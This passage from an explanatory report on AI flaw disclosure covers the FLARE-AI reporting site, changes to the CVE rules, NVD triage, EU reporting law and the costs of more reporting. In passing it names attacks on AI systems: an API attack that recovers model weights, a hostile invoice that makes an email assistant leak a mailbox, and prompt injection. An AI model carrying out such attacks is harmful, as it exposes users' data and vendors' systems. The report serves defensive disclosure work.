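FLARE-AI covers the most kinds of information while requiring few answers, because it shows further questions only where they apply. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has caused harm, whether somebody could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the user answers "yes" to the last, the site stops the report and directs them to the proper authorities, because merely possessing such material can be a crime. The other two answers determine whether the site classifies the case as an incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard.

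The finder then names the system, describes the flaw and selects its effects from a list. Optional fields cover the steps to reproduce the flaw, statistics on how often it works, the access an attacker would need and the finder's plans for publication. Longpre and colleagues give a sample report on an attack that recovered part of the internal weights of OpenAI models through the ordinary API. It lists the severity as high, query access as the only access an attacker needs, and a plan to publish within 30 days.

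FLARE-AI turns the answers into a file that other software can read. It suggests recipients based on the product the finder named, which can include developers, coordinators such as CERT/CC and public databases. The finder can change the selection, or download the file and send it privately. If a researcher found that a hostile invoice could make the clerk's assistant leak the mailbox, one report could go to the vendor of the assistant, the developer of its model and a coordinator. With the existing forms, the researcher would have to fill in a separate form for each recipient.

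That is how the routing is meant to work, but when the site opened on 1 July 2026, it delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). For the others, it produced the file and a list of addressees.

The evidence on FLARE-AI so far concerns the form's design. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations in the summer of 2025. Security researchers among them used early versions to report real flaws they had found, and the team clarified confusing terms and added missing options. This is a sound way to design a form, but the paper leaves to future research whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes. Zhu and colleagues published no figures on its use.

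FLARE-AI addresses several obstacles to reporting flaws. Finders often do not know where to write or which of several companies is responsible, and a fuller report is harder to dismiss as impossible to reproduce. But the site keeps no public list of its own, so a vendor that receives a report can still fix the flaw and say nothing. The public then learns of the flaw only if the finder discloses it, for example by sending the report to a database that publishes it.

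FLARE-AI also does little to record an agent's tools and permissions, the detail that customers most lack. The kinds of information in the survey include the attacker's access and the components affected, but not these. A careful finder can put them in the description, but a separate field would let people search for every flaw in, say, assistants that can send email.

### Changes to the CVE system

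For years, the CVE system largely excluded flaws in hosted products, as *CVE and Cloud Services, Part 1* (Seifried and Chin, 2018) discusses. Version 4.0 of the CVE rules moved toward including them, and Microsoft cited it when it began to issue CVEs for critical cloud flaws. The new rules became binding on 8 August 2024 (CVE Program, 2024).

Microsoft's public vulnerability list now has a column showing whether customers need to act. The CVE rules require a tag on records for products that exist only as hosted services, and auditors can use it to find those records. Microsoft's practice addresses the argument that a flaw needs no record when customers have nothing to install, but it does not cover flaws the company rates below critical, such as the gap in Copilot's audit log.

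Under version 4.2, in force since August 2026, the vendor still has the first chance to assign an identifier. If it agrees that the flaw exists but chooses not to assign one, the finder can ask an organisation of last resort, such as MITRE, without opening a formal dispute. If the flaw is already public and the vendor refuses or does not answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation must decide whether the flaw qualifies for an identifier. A vendor loses its first chance if it requires people requesting an identifier to accept terms that hinder publication of the record.

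These rules fit Guan's cases well. All three vendors paid for the reports, which suggests that they accepted the flaws as real. The flaws have also been public since April 2026, so Guan or anyone else could request identifiers now. But somebody has to know the rules and make the request, and a vendor that denies the vulnerability can still force a dispute.

Guidance on AI flaws is less settled. A working group has existed since August 2024, according to Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem*. When it showed its draft playbook to the CVE Board in October 2025, the members discussed whether to publish it as a white paper or a blog post. Under the rules, organisations that cannot clearly decide whether to assign an identifier should assign one, which favours publication in doubtful cases of prompt injection.

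NVIDIA argues that a vulnerability identifier usually belongs to the application or framework, not to the model inside it. This would help customers, because the application determines what an attacker can reach. But a weakness in one model could then appear in fifty products with no record connecting them.

The CVE rules cover designs that several products share. If developers can use a design safely, each product that uses it unsafely gets its own identifier; otherwise, the design gets a single identifier. OX Security and Anthropic disagreed about whether developers can use the Model Context Protocol's design safely. The CVEs for individual products are consistent with Anthropic's position that developers can check the input themselves.

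The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* also lets AI companies assign identifiers to flaws that their models discover, for an initial six months. A person has to validate each finding, and the company has to notify the supplier before publishing. The pilot should put more flaws in neglected software on record, but it will not do the same for the leading assistants, because participants may not assign identifiers to flaws in products whose suppliers already have that authority, as Microsoft does.

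### Fewer entries with an independent analysis

The CVE system is taking in more flaws, but the US National Vulnerability Database is analysing a smaller share of them. NIST, the standards agency that runs the database, used to add a severity score and a list of affected products to every record it could. On 15 April 2026, it began doing this only for priority cases (NIST, 2026). These include flaws in software that the US government uses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). The database still lists the other records but marks them as lowest priority.

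Vulnerability submissions to NIST grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in early 2026 they were nearly a third higher than a year before. The agency analysed almost 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. It had little choice but to set aside the unanalysed records from before March 2026, though users can email to request analysis of a particular one.

NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the organisation that submitted the record has already given one. Readers could compare Microsoft's score for EchoLeak with the database's lower one. For a similar flaw today, they would normally see only the vendor's score, and if the vendor understated the flaw's severity, readers would be less likely to have a second score to check it against.

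### What the law compels

All of these measures rely on people choosing to report or publish. European law makes some reports compulsory, but most of those reports go to an authority, not the public.

| Law | What companies must report | Who receives it | What others learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, since 11 September 2026 | Vulnerabilities under active attack, and severe security incidents | A national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Affected users get a notice |
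| Cyber Resilience Act, from 11 December 2027 | Vulnerabilities that the manufacturer has fixed | The public | A description, the severity and the remedy |
| NIS 2 Directive | Significant incidents at cloud providers and other essential services | A national authority or response team | Customers get a notice where appropriate |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents | A national authority | No routine publication |
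| AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | No routine publication |

The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU, which would normally include a coding agent that developers install on their own machines. Manufacturers must send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. From December 2027 they must also have a coordinated disclosure policy and publish the vulnerabilities they have fixed. The publication requirement directly addresses vendors that fix flaws without disclosing them.

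The Act will not cover many assistants. It applies to a remote service only if the service is part of a product, such as a server that an installed program needs in order to work. An assistant that people use only through a website generally falls outside it. The reporting duty that started in September is narrower, because it applies only when there has been an attack. Microsoft and Cato knew of no victims of the Copilot attacks, so even the maker of a fully covered product would have had nothing to report to the authorities. NIS 2 covers cloud providers, but it does not count a flaw that nobody has exploited as an incident.

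The AI Act concerns harm more than security. It defines a serious incident as one that causes, for example, a death, serious damage to property or a breach of rules that protect fundamental rights. Companies normally have 15 days to report such an incident with a high-risk system, a category that includes many tools for hiring and credit decisions but not an ordinary mail assistant. The rules for these systems were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to postpone them, in some cases until August 2028, which would in practice delay the reporting duty too. FLARE-AI's reports are not in the form that regulators such as the AI Office require, although some recipients can forward them.

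US civilian government agencies and federal IT contractors must have vulnerability disclosure policies, according to Longpre and colleagues. The requirement gives people who find vulnerabilities somewhere to report them, but it doesn't oblige anyone to publish the result. Carnegie Mellon University mentions recent federal initiatives that call for a clearing house for AI cybersecurity. Such a body could help companies coordinate, but customers would learn more only if it published what it received.

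### The case against more reporting

More reporting means more work for both finders and the organisations that receive their reports. Finders told Longpre and colleagues that long forms would put them off, while the companies that receive reports wanted more detail. Zhu and colleagues estimate that notifying a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more. FLARE-AI would save the finder most of that time, but every recipient would still have to read and check the report.

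Many recipients of vulnerability reports already have too much to check. At the July 2026 forum of the CVE Program, participants complained of duplicates, false alarms and invented findings. Stig Palmquist, who spoke about the burden on open-source maintainers, said that AI-written reports can be so long that they hide a genuine problem. FLARE-AI could make this worse, because its six required answers do not include the steps to reproduce the flaw and one careless submission could reach a dozen recipients. Requiring a working test before a report goes to several companies would help, but it would also turn away some users who noticed a real leak and cannot explain it.

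A large number of published records is less of a problem than a large number of unchecked reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) cites a forecast by the engineer Jerry Gamblin of 70,135 new CVEs in 2026, up from 48,171 in 2025. Gamblin said this growth was no catastrophe, because only a small part of the records needs urgent action. Customers can prioritise flaws from a long list if the entries contain the right facts, but not flaws that nobody recorded. This argument weakens as NIST analyses fewer entries, because sorting them becomes harder.

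The remaining worry is that publication helps attackers. The CVE Program's *Frequently Asked Questions* acknowledged years ago that any public discussion of a flaw may help them, but said the benefits were greater. The argument for publishing is stronger for hosted products, because a fix leaves no old versions to attack. Publication can still endanger other companies' products with the same weakness, so those companies should hear of it before the public does. This is the best reason for sending one report to several developers.

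But the more recipients a report of an unfixed flaw has, the more likely the flaw is to leak. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of such flaws would attract attackers, and designed FLARE-AI to keep no copies of the reports, though the recipients still keep theirs. Finders can reduce the risk by writing only to companies whose products share the weakness, if they can find out which model, tools and safeguards each product uses.
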